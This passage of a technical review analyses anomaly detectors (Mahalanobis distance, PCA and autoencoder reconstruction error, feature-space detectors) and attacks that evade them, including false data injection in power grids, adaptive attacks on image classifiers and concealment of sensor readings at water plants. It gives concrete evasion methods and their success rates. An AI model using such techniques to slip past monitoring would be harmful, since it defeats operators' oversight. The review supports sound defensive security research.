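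Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for adversarial images both on and off the data manifold. They generated one data set by rotating, shifting and distorting letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial images left the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest legitimate image was nearly always the original. To find on-manifold examples, they changed a generator's settings, such as a letter's slant, instead of the image's pixels. For real images, they first had to train a generator for each class.

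On-manifold adversarial examples existed in all the data sets that Stutz and colleagues tested, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. When the researchers increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifier's test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that the model could have met in normal use. If so, the remedy is a more accurate model, because a detector that looks for abnormal inputs has nothing to detect.

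### An attack measured against a chi-squared check

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tested the idea on data in columns, which are closer to sensor records than images are. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and rebuilds the record from it. Their attack changes the code until the rebuilt record fools a classifier. They then applied a chi-squared check at the 95% level to the Mahalanobis distance of the codes. For comparison, they ran a standard one-step attack that changes the original columns directly. Against a simple neural network, the results were:

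| Data set | Direct attack: success | Direct attack: flagged | Code attack: success | Code attack: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Forest cover | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |
| Census income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 77.0% | 0% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Credit risk | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |

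On the phishing data, the code attack fooled the classifier slightly more often than the direct attack and avoided most of the alarms. Its objective did not include the check, so an adaptive attacker could probably avoid more of them. On the electricity and digit data, the check missed every example from the direct attack too, so staying close to normal data gave no advantage there.

We can infer little from these figures about how well a monitor on the original channels would do. He and colleagues ran the check on codes from the same autoencoder that the attack used, which may favour the attack. Their printed formula also compares the distance, not its square, with the chi-squared threshold. For the 16-number codes used on the phishing data, this would set the limit at a distance of 26.3 instead of the correct 5.1. If their software did the same, the check was far too lenient. They also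 count any change in the classifier's answer as a success, but some of the altered records may really have belonged to the other class. Stutz and colleagues require that the correct answer stay the same.

The credit data had only 1,000 records, and the autoencoder trained on them reconstructed records poorly. The code attack succeeded only 9.4% of the time on this data. An attacker who wants to stay within the normal range first needs enough normal data to learn its distribution. At a plant, this may mean recording the channels for a long time before changing anything.

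## What reconstruction error cannot see

A reconstruction monitor measures how closely its model can reproduce a reading, so an attacker can use readings outside the normal range if the model can still reproduce them. Most models can reproduce many readings that the plant never generates. For principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest reconstruction model, we can say exactly which ones.

PCA keeps the k principal components along which normal data vary most and discards the other d − k. If the kept components are the columns of a matrix U, the model's version of a reading x is x̂ = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ), the closest point to x that those components can reach. The score is the squared length of what is left over, which engineers call the Q statistic or the squared prediction error:

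$$Q = \lVert (I-UU^{\top})(x-\mu)\rVert^2$$

Suppose an attacker adds δ = Uc, a combination of the kept components with any coefficients c. The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so UᵀU = I and

$$(I-UU^{\top})(x+Uc-\mu) = (I-UU^{\top})(x-\mu) + Uc - U(U^{\top}U)c = (I-UU^{\top})(x-\mu)$$

The residual doesn't change, so Q stays the same however large c is.

### Two scores for two sets of directions

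The squared Mahalanobis distance covers the kept and the discarded components together. With z_j as the reading's score on component j and v_j as the normal variance along it,

$$D^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{z_j^2}{v_j}}_{T^2} + \sum_{j=k+1}^{d}\frac{z_j^2}{v_j}, \qquad Q = \sum_{j=k+1}^{d} z_j^2$$

The first sum is Hotelling's T² computed only on the kept components. Process monitoring systems usually use T² and Q together, because each leaves out the directions that the other covers.

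Suppose three flow meters measure the same pipe. Each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its mean, and every pair of meters has a correlation of 0.95. The first principal component, along which all three readings rise together, has a variance of 2.9, and the other two have variances of 0.05. With k = 1, the model replaces each reading with the average of the three. If the operator splits a 1% false-alarm rate equally between the two scores, the limits are 7.9 for T² and 0.53 for Q.

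| Reading | Model's version | T² | Q | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | neither |
| (10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 10) | 103 | 0 | T² |
| (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | Q |
| (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 6 | Q |

With Q alone, an attacker who can write to all three meters could report any flow undetected. Adding T² limits the attacker to about 2.8 standard deviations on each meter.

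Q also doesn't divide by v_j, so it is least sensitive along the discarded components with the smallest variance. Suppose a three-channel monitor discards two components with variances of 0.5 and 0.005. A shift of ten standard deviations along the second adds only 0.5 to Q. The 1% threshold is about 3.3, so the monitor flags the shifted reading about 1.8% of the time, while D² would flag it almost every time.

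### The same gap in power grids

Grid operators use readings from hundreds of power meters to estimate the state of their network, mainly the voltage angle at each junction, or bus. In the linear approximation called the DC model, the readings are x = Hs + e, where s is the state, e is meter error and the matrix H describes how the lines connect the buses. Software finds the state ŝ that best fits the readings and checks the residual x − Hŝ. If the errors are Gaussian with known variance, the squared length of the scaled residual follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of meters minus the number of state variables.

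Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can add any error of the form Hc to the readings without changing this residual. The estimated state moves from ŝ to ŝ + c, so the fitted and reported readings both move by Hc and the difference between them stays the same. By choosing c, the attacker sets the exact error in the estimate. The three meters on one pipe are a simple example, with the flow as the only state variable and H a column of three ones.

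The attacker has to know H, which depends on the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. Liu and colleagues point out that maintenance and unexpected outages often change the layout, and that normally only control centres have the current version. The attacker also has to control every meter on which Hc is not zero. Liu and colleagues prove that some undetectable error exists for any set of compromised meters larger than the number of meters minus the number of state variables. In a standard test network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, that guarantee requires about 820 meters. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, and in most cases needed only 10 to put a specific false value into one state variable.

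An attacker who can only approximate an error of the form Hc may still succeed, because the threshold is set to allow some residual from ordinary meter error. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that this allowance let an attacker inject errors even when the exact attack was impossible.

The DC model becomes inaccurate in large grids, which may limit attacks designed with it. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that residual tests also have this weakness under the full nonlinear model. In that model, the physically possible readings form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, and residual tests may fail to distinguish false readings on that surface from normal ones.

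A residual test treats every state as equally plausible because it has no counterpart to T². Liu and colleagues cite a proposal to add prior knowledge of which states are likely. They also think experienced operators might notice an implausible state that the software accepted.

### Autoencoders far from their training data

Autoencoders rebuild each reading from a short code, the output of a narrow layer called the bottleneck. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) asked whether such a network can miss anomalies in the same way PCA does. Their worst case is a point that lies far from all the training data but has a reconstruction error no greater than that of any training point.

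A fully trained linear autoencoder provably gives zero error to some points far from all the training data. With a code of k numbers, it uses the same subspace as the first k principal components. Its encoder may mix the k numbers in any invertible way, but the decoder undoes the mixing, so the network computes the PCA reconstruction. This reconstruction has zero error everywhere in the subspace, including at points arbitrarily far from every training point. Networks with bias terms behave the same way, because the best biases subtract the mean and add it back.

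Most autoencoders are nonlinear, often because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes consider normal data that lie on the diagonal of a plane, where both channels are equal. If the training data run from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), one ReLU can encode them by averaging the two channels and adding 1, which keeps its input from going negative. The decoder then subtracts 1 and copies the result to both channels. This reconstructs every training point exactly, but it also reconstructs (1000, 1000) exactly, so that distant point has no reconstruction error. For (−1000, −1000), the ReLU outputs zero and the decoder returns (−1, −1), which gives a very large error. Larger ReLU networks can behave similarly because, far enough beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear.

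The researchers then trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on synthetic two-channel data and counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect:

| Normal data | Units | Where the network also reconstructed well |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian cluster | ReLU | Well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the normal region |
| Noisy curve | ReLU | Still larger areas outside the data |
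| Two Gaussian clusters | ReLU | An area between the clusters |
| One Gaussian cluster | Sigmoid | No large area beyond the data |
| Two Gaussian clusters | Sigmoid | A band between the clusters, with lower error than many normal points |

Sigmoid units level off at large inputs, which prevents the runaway extrapolation, but they are harder to train in deep networks.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on images of handwritten digits. They scanned the possible codes, decoded each into an image, and measured the network's error in reconstructing that image. A network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s reconstructed one image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The image shared some strokes with the digits but resembled none of them. For a network trained on 0s and 1s, an image that mixed the two had an error of 0.022,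 compared with a training minimum of 1.61. The paper defines the error as an average over pixels, but the pixels lie between 0 and 1, so an average could not exceed 1. The reported errors are probably sums, which would not affect the comparison.

The image results support a weaker claim than the proof does. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the images are unfamiliar but cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Another area of low error contained slanted 1s, which are legitimate digits. The failures also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. This is a problem for an operator with only normal data, who has no direct way to tell whether a particular network will fail.

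For a plant, extrapolation is the easier failure to handle, because per-channel limits would reject (1000, 1000) immediately. But they would accept a point between two clusters if each channel stayed within its range.

### Why anomalies come back intact

One explanation is the identity shortcut, in which the network learns to copy any input. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue by counting equations and unknowns that this cannot happen if the code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layers on either side of it. A simpler argument gives a stronger result, because a linear bottleneck that is at all smaller than its neighbouring layers loses at least one direction and so cannot copy every input. But it can still copy many abnormal inputs, as PCA does. Bouman and Heskes used codes of one or two numbers,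 so the shortcut doesn't explain the failures they found.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) gives two other reasons why autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Encoders and decoders are smooth functions, so a network that reproduces two clusters tends to reproduce the points between them too. Networks also learn parts separately, so they can reproduce invalid combinations of those parts. A network trained on every digit except 9 reconstructed 9s well, perhaps because overlapping a 4 and a 7 gives a similar shape. With 1 as the missing digit, the AUROC was 0.131, so 1s usually had lower error than the familiar digits.

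Both causes could affect plant data. The pump from the earlier Mahalanobis example, which runs at a flow of 0 or 10, could have a low reconstruction error at 5. If one stage of a plant reported daytime readings while another reported night-time readings, the input would combine familiar parts. In both cases, every reading could be within its normal range.

### Narrower codes and stored examples

The simplest repair is a narrower bottleneck, which leaves fewer directions for the network to reproduce. The best width varies widely between tasks. In this table, the first two columns are from Cai and colleagues and the last two from Yoon and colleagues. All the values are AUROCs:

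| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays | Brain scans | Missing digit 9, plain autoencoder | Missing digit 9, normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.723 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.614 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.926 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0.546 | 0.830 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the code should hold just enough information to describe normal data. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that amount in advance, and *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, notes that researchers still choose the code's width from test results. An operator who doesn't know what the attack will look like can't choose the width that way. Even if the code is a single number, the network can still reproduce readings along a line or curve.

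A memory module restricts what the decoder receives. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu et al., 2019) describes a network that stores a set of typical codes learned from normal data. The network compares each new code with the stored ones, gives the most similar ones positive weights that add up to 1, and sets very small weights to zero. The decoder then works from the weighted average instead of the original code. The average stays within the range of the stored codes, which should prevent unlimited extrapolation, but it can still fall between two clusters.

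The gains were mostly small. AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on handwritten digits, from 0.571 to 0.609 on colour photographs, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on one set of surveillance videos. On network-traffic records with 120 variables, the closest of these tests to sensor data, recall rose from 0.936 to 0.966 and precision from 0.933 to 0.963. When Cai and colleagues tested the same method, it raised AUROC on the chest X-rays from 0.675 to 0.696 but lowered it on a second set of brain scans from 0.826 to 0.639. A plain autoencoder with the best width did better than the memory module on all four of their data sets. One likely reason is that a network restricted to stored examples also reconstructs normal inputs less accurately.

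### Scoring the code as well as the error

Another fix adds a score for the code itself, such as its Mahalanobis distance from the codes of normal data. This extends T² to autoencoders. For a linear network, the added score covers everything reconstruction error misses, because any movement within the reproducible subspace changes the code. For a nonlinear network, Bouman and Heskes report that it doesn't always work. Their mixture of 0 and 1 had a code at the border between the two digits, close to normal codes. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups would probably give it a normal score.

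A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the codes might do better, but the evidence is weak. DAGMM, a network of this type, performed about as well as a plain autoencoder on the network-traffic data used by Gong and colleagues. In the missing-digit tests by Yoon and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

Ordinary training lowers the error on normal data and does nothing to raise it elsewhere. The normalised autoencoder by Yoon and colleagues changes this by turning the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into a probability density:

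$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx$$

T is a scale constant. Total probability must equal 1, so the network can't reconstruct every input with low error. At each training step, a random search finds inputs that the network currently reconstructs well. The update then lowers the error on the training data and raises it on those inputs. As the network comes to match the data, the two effects cancel.

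Averaged over the ten missing digits, AUROC was 0.677 for a plain autoencoder and 0.955 for the normalised version. For the digit 1, it rose from 0.131 to 0.919. With photographs as normal data, the plain autoencoder almost always gave uniform grey images a lower error than the photographs, so its AUROC was only 0.006. The normalised version reached 0.963.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the repairs, but the method depends on its search finding the abnormal inputs that the network reproduces. In a shorter run, removing one stage of the search lowered AUROC from 0.957 to 0.839, and changing the geometry of the code lowered it to 0.662. Normalisation also made detection worse when the code had eight numbers or fewer (see the table above). *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) found that the broader family of models this method belongs to still struggles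 with high-dimensional data. All these tests used naturally unusual inputs, so they don't show how well the method would detect inputs from an attacker who searches for what the training missed.

In the linear case, normalisation makes the monitor equivalent to the Mahalanobis check. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalised autoencoder whose code is at least as wide as its input becomes a Gaussian model with the covariance of the training data, so its reconstruction error is D² multiplied by a constant. This removes the unlimited blind spot, but an attacker can still make any change that keeps D² below the chi-squared threshold.

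Bouman and Heskes recommend that users at least search a trained network for abnormal inputs that it reproduces. When the code has many dimensions, they suggest a gradient-based search instead of a grid search. The search can reveal a problem with the network but can't rule one out.

### Averaging over channels

Most reconstruction monitors average the squared error over all d channels, which dilutes a deviation in one of them. If the attacker raises one channel's residual from zero to a, the average rises by only a²/d. When normal residuals are independent, Gaussian and of equal variance, the averaged error has the same power as the chi-squared test. As with per-channel limits and D², separate limits on each residual are therefore better than the averaged error at catching a large change in one channel and worse at catching small changes spread over many.

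Unequal noise makes the dilution worse. Suppose the residuals of 50 channels have a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of one more channel have a standard deviation of 0.01. If an attacker shifts that last channel's residual by 0.1, it moves ten standard deviations, but the average error rises by only about 2%. A monitor with a threshold that flags 1% of normal readings would flag about 1.2% of the altered ones. A limit on that channel's own residual would catch almost all of them. Dividing each residual by its normal standard deviation before averaging would also help, although the other 50 channels would still add noise to the average.

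Per-channel residual limits give no protection against changes that the model reproduces exactly, because those leave every channel's residual as it was.

The limits don't always identify the right channel either. In the example of three meters on one pipe, suppose an attacker raises two of them by 3. The model reconstructs (3, 3, 0) as (2, 2, 2), leaving residuals of 1, 1 and −2. The monitor raises an alarm, but the largest residual belongs to the one meter the attacker didn't change. Early grid software removed the meter with the largest normalised residual and repeated the test, which here would leave two false readings that agree with each other. Liu and colleagues describe later methods that test groups of suspect meters together. These methods still rely on the overall residual to detect an error, so an error of the form Hc never triggers them.

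## Mahalanobis detectors on neural-network features

A Mahalanobis detector can compute D² on a neural network's features, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces, instead of on the raw readings. Most research on this method uses photographs. Two pictures of dogs may differ in almost every pixel, so a single Gaussian fits raw pixels badly. A network trained to tell dogs from trucks gives most pictures of dogs similar features, so the features of normal inputs form one cluster for each class.

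The pump with two operating modes shows why clusters help. Under a single Gaussian fitted to both modes, an impossible flow of 5 has a D² of zero. With a separate mean for each mode and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same flow is 50 standard deviations from either mean, and its D² is 2,500.

A network computes its answer from its last layer of features, so an attack that changes the answer has to change those features, even if it changes the pixels too little for anyone to see.

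### How the detector works

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector of this kind that works with any trained classifier and doesn't require retraining it:

1. Pass the training images through the network, record the features f(x) of each one, and average them within each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
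2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. Every class shares this matrix.
3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

$$D^2_{\min}(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

4. Change the image slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, then compute the distance again.
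5. Repeat the calculation at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and add up the results with a weight for each layer.

The fourth and fifth steps improve detection considerably. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using photographs of house numbers as the abnormal images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first three steps detected 54.5% of the house numbers. Adding the fourth step raised this to 92.3%, and adding the fifth raised it to 96.4%.

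The layer weights come from a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, trained on normal and abnormal images, so the detector needs some attacked images to learn from. The detector's final score is a weighted sum of distances at several layers and doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold has to come from held-out data.

If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax, the usual last stage of a classifier. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian with a shared covariance. The softmax form doesn't prove this, because other distributions can lead to the same softmax. As supporting evidence, they report that choosing the nearest class mean classified 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared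 with 93.6% for the network's own output.

### Results against attacks that ignored the detector

Lee and colleagues tested four attacks on image classifiers, none of which took the detector into account. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and BIM takes many smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer, and was the strongest of the four.

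The best earlier method, called LID, judged an image by the pattern of its distances to its nearest neighbours among normal images. For one network (a 34-layer ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained only on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
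| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The paper's introduction describes the CW result as a rise in the detection rate from 82.9% to 95.8% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The results section gives almost the same numbers as AUROCs, so the introduction probably mislabels them. This could lead an operator to overestimate how many attacks the detector catches. If normal and attacked scores were both Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.958 would mean detecting about 79% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 55% at 1%.

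The last two columns show results for a detector trained on only the simplest attack. It still detected CW well, but its AUROC for DeepFool fell from 0.916 to 0.781, and from 0.957 to 0.722 on a network trained to read house numbers. Even against attackers who ignore the detector, its performance depends on which attacks it was trained on.

### Why the distance detects attacks

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that Gaussian classes explain why the detector works. They plotted the classes in a network with only two features and found that each spread outwards from the centre in its own direction, like the spokes of a wheel, so the classes could not share a covariance. They wanted to know why the detector still worked well on larger networks.

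Part of the answer follows from the formula. With ten classes, the class means differ from one another in at most nine directions. If the last layer has 512 features, we can whiten them and split the score into two parts:

$$D^2_{\min} = \min_c \lVert a-m_c\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2$$

Here a is the position of the image's features in those nine directions, m_c is the position of class c, and r is the deviation in the other 503 directions. The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is nearest, but it accounts for 503 of the 512 units in an average normal score. Similarly, the softmax's class probabilities depend only on nine differences between weighted sums of the features, so changes in the remaining 503 directions don't affect them.

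Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments, described earlier, are consistent with this. Their classifier was just as accurate with only the first nine principal components, while detecting unfamiliar images relied almost entirely on the other 503. The two tests used slightly different components because the researchers subtracted the class means only in the detection test. When they ignored the classes and fitted one Gaussian to all the features, the 503 components from the accuracy test still gave an AUROC of 0.939.

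The results for attacks were similar. For the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the original detector had an AUROC of 0.959, a version with one Gaussian for all classes had 0.958, and the single-Gaussian version without its first nine components had 0.953. Class information mattered in some cases. For DeepFool on a data set with 100 classes, removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.735.

An oblivious attack is easy to detect because it can disturb features that don't affect the classifier's answer. Its objective covers only that answer, so it has no penalty for these extra changes. Many of those features vary very little in normal images, and D² divides by their variance, so even small disturbances can raise it a lot. Suppose an attack moves an image's features into the middle of the wrong class's cluster and also shifts each of the other 503 whitened components by half a standard deviation. If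 the features are Gaussian, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate flags the image about 89% of the time. Without those accidental shifts, the image would look like an ordinary member of the wrong class, and the check would flag it about 1% of the time.

An adaptive attacker would try to remove the accidental shifts, and removing them at the last layer would not change the network's answer. It is less clear whether this is possible in practice, because the attacker can only change the features by changing pixels, and there may be no suitable image that produces the desired features.

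### Attacks that include the distance

Lee and colleagues ran a limited test of this in an appendix. They gave the attacker full access to the network, the class means and the covariance, and generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the network assigned them to the chosen class. Their detector still separated these images from normal ones better than three rival detectors did, and they concluded that it was robust to such attacks.

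The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The attack made images from scratch instead of disguising a change to a real one. Its stated objective also used the plain distance and left out the fourth step's small corrective change to the image. Lee and colleagues note that this step was very useful in detecting the images, and an attacker with full access could have included it in the objective.

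*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides a more direct test. Its unusual attack makes a large, visible change to an image while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer. In a pilot study, five people recognised only about 9% of images changed by the amount used in the main test, but the network remained fully confident about all of them.

D² on the last layer of features flagged every image altered by an oblivious version of this attack, with the threshold set on held-out images for a 5% false-alarm rate. Two detectors based on the network's output flagged none of them, because the output looked normal.

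Borji then added the distance to the attack's objective:

$$\min_{x'}\; \text{loss}(x',y) + \kappa\, d(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert \ge \varepsilon$$

The first term keeps the original answer y, d is the Mahalanobis distance of the altered image's features, and κ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evasion. The constraint keeps the change to the original image x large. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the results were:

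| Weight on evasion (κ) | Attack success | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by a separately fitted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

A very small weight on evasion was enough to eliminate detection. The attack began to fail only when that weight was much larger than necessary.

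The last column is for a detector fitted to different images, so the attacker did not have its exact mean and covariance. Lee and colleagues had argued that an attacker would struggle to obtain these because they come from the training data. This result suggests that an attacker's own estimates are good enough. Borji concludes that the attacker only needs to know that some feature-distance detector is in use. That overstates the result a little, because both detectors used features from the same network, to which the attacker had full access.

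These changes to the detector's design did not stop adaptive attacks. An attack on the last layer's detector also evaded a version with a separate covariance for each class. A detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the adversarial images, but when the attack targeted both layers, none of these detectors caught any, and the attack succeeded as often as before. The version with separate covariances had initially flagged every adaptive image, but Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit it, and it also flagged 77% of new normal images.

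The detector was weaker on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. When the attack made no attempt to evade detection, the detector flagged only 43% to 50% of images with large changes and 1% to 33% of those with smaller changes. At κ = 0.001, the adaptive attack again succeeded every time, and detection fell to at most 1%. A detector that works on one network's features may therefore do poorly on another's, even against an oblivious attacker.

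### An easier case for the attacker

Borji's attack has an advantage over most attacks on classifiers because it only needs the altered image to keep the original's answer and D². Any image that reproduces the original's features does this. A network like the ones above reduces a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, so very different images can have nearly the same features.

An attacker who wants the network to misclassify an image has a harder task, because the features have to move to another class's cluster while the other 503 components stay normal, usually with only a slight change to the image. Borji's detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial images made by an attacker unaware of the detector, but Borji didn't test an adaptive attack that keeps those components normal.

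Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of ten detectors do cover small input changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Adaptive attacks completely defeated two of the ten (see the first section). Kamoi and Kobayashi note that the methods Carlini and Wagner bypassed included some based on principal components and on density estimates of a network's features, which are closely related to the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues' detector appeared a year later, so it wasn't among the ten.

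Together, these studies are strong evidence that D² on features won't stop an attacker who has full access to the network. They leave one combination untested, an adaptive attack with small changes against Lee and colleagues' full five-step detector. We expect this attack to succeed because every step of the detector is a calculation the attacker can include in the objective, though it might need noticeably larger changes to the image.

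### Comparisons from late 2026

Recent comparisons suggest that the 2018 results were optimistic even for oblivious attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline on CIFAR-10. The detector distinguished normal images from attacked ones with 91.3% accuracy for PGD, a close relative of BIM, but 73.6% for CW and 68.9% for AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. For blurring, rotation, changes to individual pixels and changes to an image's frequencies, its accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve if half the images were attacked.

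Kaul and colleagues tried six attacks on a vision transformer, and the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.65 and 0.67 for all of them. A detector that flagged every image would score 0.67 in a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked images, so this detector may have learned almost nothing useful from the network's features.

Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.999 for FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of only 73.8% that Kaul and colleagues measured. Differences in attack strength and detector tuning could explain the discrepancy. Kaul and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the baseline carefully.

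Their own detector compares a network's features for an image with its features for a second version, made by rounding pixel values according to a secret key. It was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks. When the attacker knew the design but not the key, and optimized the attack to evade the detector as well, detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three data sets. This is a much smaller drop than Borji found for D², but the result comes from the detector's designers and depends on the key staying secret.

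*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes another new detector, which uses random noise instead of distances. It adds the noise to a medical image and measures how much the classifier's output changes. Noise tends to undo an adversarial perturbation and so change the output, but it hardly changes the output for a normal image. Across three sets of scans and three networks, the method detected an average of 94.8% of attacked images with 3.0% false alarms. The test used FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, whose standard forms aren't designed to evade the detector, so the result is comparable with Lee and colleagues' results but not with Borji's adaptive test.

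### From images to sensor data

All of these experiments used images, so their detection rates do not apply to a plant. Part of the reasoning still applies, because an attacker with a copy of a network that reads sensor channels can also calculate its features and add the Mahalanobis distance to the attack objective.

Mahalanobis detectors on network features also miss some changes to the input because the network compresses it. Suppose a network turns the 51 channels of a SWaT record into 16 features. At any reading, there are at least 35 independent directions in which a small change to the channels leaves the features almost unchanged. D² on the features can't detect movement along these directions, for the same reason that reconstruction error can't detect movement along the components that PCA keeps. D² on the original channels covers them, so a feature-based score is better as an addition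 to the ordinary check than as a replacement for it.

Limited access makes attacks on sensor data harder. In the image tests, the attacker could change every pixel, including any that would reveal the attack. An attacker at a plant who can write to only 20 of the 51 channels is guaranteed just four independent directions that leave all 16 features unchanged, and one who can write to 16 or fewer may have none. The false readings also have to agree with the true ones in the other channels.

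Sensor attacks also face different constraints from image attacks, which usually have to leave the picture looking the same to a person. People rarely inspect 51 channels every second, so a sensor attacker may be able to make much larger changes. But consecutive readings have to be consistent with each other, unlike separate photographs, and a monitor that checks this consistency may catch a record whose features look normal.

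Lee and colleagues' method also needs labelled classes, which many plants lack. The fault-diagnosis networks that Chen and Yan attacked have a class for each type of fault. A plant with only normal data could use its operating modes as classes, or take features from an autoencoder's code. Either choice changes which directions the features preserve, and Borji's vision-transformer results show that this can strongly affect detection. An operator would have to measure detection again for each network, against an attacker who includes the Mahalanobis distance in the attack objective.

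## Concealment attacks tested on water-system sensor data

Much of the testing of concealment attacks has used data from three water systems. SWaT is the treatment plant described in the first section. WADI, at the same university, is a scaled-down distribution network with reservoirs and consumer tanks. BATADAL, named after the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms competition, is a computer simulation of a town's water network.

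| Data set | Type | Channels | Normal data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Real testbed | 51, every second | 7 days | 36 in 4 days |
| WADI | Real testbed | 82 of 103 sensors, every second | 14 days | 15 in 2 days |
| BATADAL | Simulation | 43, every 15 minutes | 365 days | 14 |

The figures for WADI and BATADAL describe the versions that Erba and colleagues used to test the autoencoder introduced in the first section. Erba and colleagues simulated the BATADAL attacks again without concealment because the original recordings already included some falsified readings. The autoencoder then had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, counted by time step, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% on both.

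In every test, the physical attack is already under way, and the attacker changes only the readings the monitor receives. Erba and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In the replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day in place of current ones. In the optimised attack, the attacker has full access to the detector, including its threshold, and searches each channel's normal range for values that bring the score below that threshold. In the third, the attacker knows only that the detector uses some form of reconstruction, and trains a separate autoencoder on recorded normal readings to turn each abnormal reading into one that resembles normal operation.

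When the attacker could read and write every channel, recall fell sharply in all cases:

| Data set | No concealment | Replay | Optimised attack | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

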